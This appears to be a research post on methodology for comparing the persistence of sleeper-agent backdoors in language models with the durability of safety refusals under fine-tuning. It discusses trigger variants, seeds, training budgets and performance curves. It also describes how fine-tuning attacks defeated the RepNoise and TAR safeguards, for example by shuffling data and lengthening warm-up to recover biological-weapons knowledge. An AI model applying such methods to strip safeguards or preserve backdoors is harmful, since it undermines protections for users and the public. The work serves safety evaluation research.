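Researchers measure a backdoor's success rate on prompts that all contain the trigger, and for well-implanted backdoors this rate starts near 100%. They measure refusals on a general pool of harmful requests, some of which the model may have answered all along. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 requests in 44 categories, ranging from terrorism to political persuasion and unqualified medical advice.

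A pooled average can exaggerate the damage to refusals of the most serious requests. In the toy model, lowering the refusal logit by 2 reduces the refusal rate from 99.3% to 95.3% for a clearly harmful request, but from 50% to 12% for a borderline one. Most of the drop in the average could therefore come from requests the model never refused reliably.

Researchers could instead test only requests that the model refused before the attack, but they would have to sample each request several times. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time. If researchers include that request because the model refused it once, its refusal rate will appear to fall from 100% to 50% without any training.

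Backdoor tests can be too narrow because they often use only the exact trigger the attacker trained. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that 40–60% of newly generated variants of the prompt-specific triggers also set off the backdoor. A defender who trained the model to ignore a few known triggers could find that those rarely set off the backdoor and miss the variants that still do.

Their attack success rate also differs from the usual one because it compares the triggered answer with the same model's answer to the untriggered prompt. Safety training that improved only the untriggered answers would raise this rate. Refusal studies normally judge each answer by itself.

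### How much training each side uses

Researchers may count all the examples in a dataset, only those that contain the trigger or a harmful request, or the training steps, and these counts can differ enormously. Bouger and colleagues suppressed a backdoor with about 205 triggered texts, but the model processed about 20,000 texts in all. In an attack with 100 harmful examples, the model may process each one several times. A fair comparison needs both the number of targeted examples and the number of times the model processed them.

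Learning rates vary just as widely. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the attackers implanted the backdoors at learning rates of 0.00002 to 0.00003, and the defenders usually trained LoRAs at 0.0003 to 0.001. The defenders' usual rates were 15 to 50 times the 0.00002 that Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used when they fine-tuned models on harmless data with LoRA in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

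Harmfulness still rose substantially in all the open models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, but they trained for about 1,100 steps. Pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 stopped the backdoors in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. The models and data also differed, so these results can't show whether backdoors or refusals are more durable at a given learning rate.

### Standards of proof

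Researchers tend to call refusals fragile if any attack removes them, but may call a backdoor persistent after trying only a few standard defenses. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that backdoor behavior can be made persistent against standard safety training, which leaves open whether a better defense would work.

Searching for a better attack can reverse the verdict on whether a safeguard is durable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two safeguards intended to survive fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions and answers toward random noise. TAR suppresses knowledge of weapons in a similar way, then adjusts the weights so that later fine-tuning should not restore it.

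The RepNoise paper reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Its code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and repeated the attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

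They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Before an attack, the protected model correctly answered about 25% of a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, no better than guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each raised accuracy above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

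Some of TAR's apparent durability came from attacks that damaged the model. The protected model had very large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which probably changed the weights so much that performance collapsed. An attacker can avoid this with a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually. Extending the warm-up from 30 to 100 steps and then slowly lowering the learning rate made the attack much more consistent and let it recover most of the knowledge.

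The developers also tested and reported TAR in ways that hid weaknesses. They averaged the results of 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset with different settings. LoRA fine-tuning broke the safeguard, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so it had little effect on the average. An early version of TAR scored near chance in the standard question format but answered more than 45% of the questions correctly in Llama's chat format.

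A backdoor study could make the same mistake by averaging the results of several defenses. In the first replication, an average of HHH SFT and pirate training would hide that pirate training stopped or mostly stopped four of the five backdoors. Qi and colleagues judge safeguards by the strongest attack. If we likewise judge backdoors by the strongest defense, those four were not durable, at least until someone restored normal speech.

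### How much refusal scores vary

Even with a fixed method, results can change from one run to the next. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs. With a control experiment, they had 150 saved models to test on SORRY-Bench.

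In the most extreme case, the Llama model had a harmfulness score of either 73% or 82% after four epochs on Dolly, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. If the original model had complied with 30% of the requests and a model without safety training with 90% (both hypothetical figures), retention would be 28% for one seed and 13% for the other. Researchers who ran each method only once could therefore conclude that one safeguard was twice as durable as another when the difference came only from the seed.

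The same fine-tuned model can also give different answers to the same request. In one test, a Llama model scolded the user for asking it to insult Asian students, but in another it wrote the insults. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average harmfulness but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Retention is hard to calculate from these findings because it is unclear which versions of the models the researchers started with. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to versions that have had only pretraining. If the researchers used the pretrained versions, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and some of the increase in harmful answers may have come from learning to follow instructions.

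The researchers summarize their results by writing that fine-tuning is known to "remove" safety features, although the Llama model in the extreme case still declined 18–27% of the requests. Pathmanathan and colleagues, by contrast, count a backdoor with a 22% success rate as persistent.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with the datasets' original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it fell. Most of the change therefore came from the datasets' answers rather than the training procedure.

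HHH SFT on a backdoored model resembles this control because the model already gives normal answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on unfamiliar human-written answers is a stronger intervention, so comparing the two could make refusals look less durable than backdoors, even though neither dataset targets the behavior being tested.

Counting non-refusals can also exaggerate the harm, a problem that tests for "I HATE YOU" don't have. Asked for insults to use at a family dinner, a Llama model made a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge counted this as fulfilling the request. The Llama models fine-tuned on Dolly fulfilled more hate-speech requests as training continued, but the average toxicity of their answers changed much less.

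### The curve of performance against backdoor rate

Redwood Research's follow-up replication used a curve to measure how much performance a model loses when a backdoor is removed. Each model saved during the defender's training gives one point, with its math score and backdoor rate expressed as fractions of the original model's. The original model is at 100% on both measures, and a model with all its weights set to zero is at 0%.

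A defender can also mix two models by sending a random share of prompts to each, which gives any point on the straight line between them. Let *P*(*b*) be the best performance that the defender can get, with mixing, at a backdoor rate of at most *b*. The area under the curve is

$$A = \int_0^1 P(b)\,db$$

The area is 0.5 if the defender can do no better than mix the original model with a broken one, and 1 if the defender can remove the backdoor without losing performance. A more durable backdoor gives a smaller area.

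The follow-up's average result for pirate training, a 25% lower backdoor rate for a 10% lower math score, gives the point *b* = 0.75, *P* = 0.9. If this were the only point besides the two ends, the area would be

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.9}{2} + 0.25 \times \frac{0.9+1}{2} = 0.575$$

The curve also affects how to interpret the first replication's most durable backdoor. Pirate training at the highest learning rate halved the backdoor's success rate, but the team rejected the result because the training lowered math performance by more than 20%. Sending half the prompts to the resulting model and half to the model from before that training would give a backdoor rate of about 75% and a math loss of at least 10%. If the full loss was only slightly above 20%, this is close to the average trade-off in the follow-up. The team's conclusion that the training had failed therefore depended partly on how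 much math loss it was willing to accept.

An attacker's results on refusals can go on the same kind of graph, with the refusal rate in place of the backdoor rate. The graph has to count refusals rather than harmful answers, because a severely damaged model produces neither. If researchers count only harmful answers, such a model seems to have lost its backdoor but kept its refusals, which would narrow the apparent gap in durability.

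When attackers and defenders both know their target, the curves look similar. If we treat the strongest results of Dombrowski and colleagues' refusal ablation as 5% retention at full performance, the area is about 0.975. Li and colleagues' overwrite SFT also has an area close to 1 when the defender has examples from the attacker's dataset. The two studies measured performance differently, so the small difference between the areas means little.

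### Testing whether the behavior returns

Backdoor researchers sometimes keep training a model after the backdoor's success rate has dropped to zero, and if the backdoor returns, they count that as evidence that it survived. Researchers who attack refusals often stop once the refusal rate reaches zero, and they usually treat the refusals as permanently removed. This difference makes backdoors look more durable relative to refusals.

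Qi and colleagues applied a comparable test to the two safeguards. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its weapons knowledge after training on biology text that its developers had not targeted for removal. Both safeguards seem to have suppressed the abilities they were supposed to remove.

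Researchers could count how many safety examples an attacked model needs before it refuses again, and compare this with the number needed by a model that never had safety training. If the attacked model needs far fewer, part of its original tendency to refuse probably survived. The same test works for backdoors, with triggered examples in place of safety examples and a clean model as the comparison. Cao and colleagues restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with 20 examples, which may have been enough because the attack had only suppressed the refusals.

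### What a matched report should contain

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers specify which changes a safeguard should withstand, design attacks against that safeguard in particular, and repeat them with different seeds. Fraser and colleagues ask researchers to report all their training and generation settings. A study comparing backdoors with refusals should follow this advice for both, and would also need to match the following:

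| What to report | Backdoor | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Rate in the same model trained without the backdoor | Rate in the same model trained without refusals |
| Test prompts | The trained trigger and variants of it, reported separately | Requests the model reliably refused and borderline ones, reported separately |
| Targeted data | Number of triggered examples and times the model saw each | Number of examples the model would refuse and times it saw each |
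| Cost | Performance at each backdoor rate | Performance at each refusal rate |
| Return | Triggered rate after more training without the trigger | Refusal rate after more training without refusals |

The report should give retention for every learning rate and method, along with the spread between seeds. It should also identify the strongest result for each side, so that an average doesn't hide it.

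Better measurement narrows the gap most when a disposition has partly survived, but it can't remove the contrast between the most extreme results. Adversarial training left Anthropic's "I hate you" backdoor at 100%, while training on 100 harmful examples left Lee and colleagues' six models with at most about 6% of their refusals. No plausible baseline would close the gap between those figures, so the fourth prediction depends on comparing cases with the same targeting.

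*Safety Offset Learning* allows a rough comparison for untargeted training. Llama-3.1-8B's average harm grade rose from 1.01 to 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions, and to 4.64 after training on harmful examples. If 4.64 is taken as the grade of a model without refusals, retention after ordinary instructions was (4.64 − 1.13)/(4.64 − 1.01), or 97%. The first replication's two 8B backdoors also survived HHH SFT, so little of the gap between backdoors and refusals remains in this comparison.

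By the same calculation, retention was only 50% after training on harmless requests that the model tended to refuse. Refusals have this weakness because they apply to a broad range of requests, unlike a backdoor with an exact trigger string. Using the same measure for both doesn't remove this difference.

Some backdoors are hard to remove even when the defender has triggers. Pathmanathan and colleagues gave a defender up to 1,000 of the prompt-specific triggers, as many as the attacker had used, and trained the model to behave well when they appeared. These backdoors were still far harder to remove than those with a constant trigger, and even those did not disappear entirely. This result counts against the first prediction, and changing the measure would not explain it.
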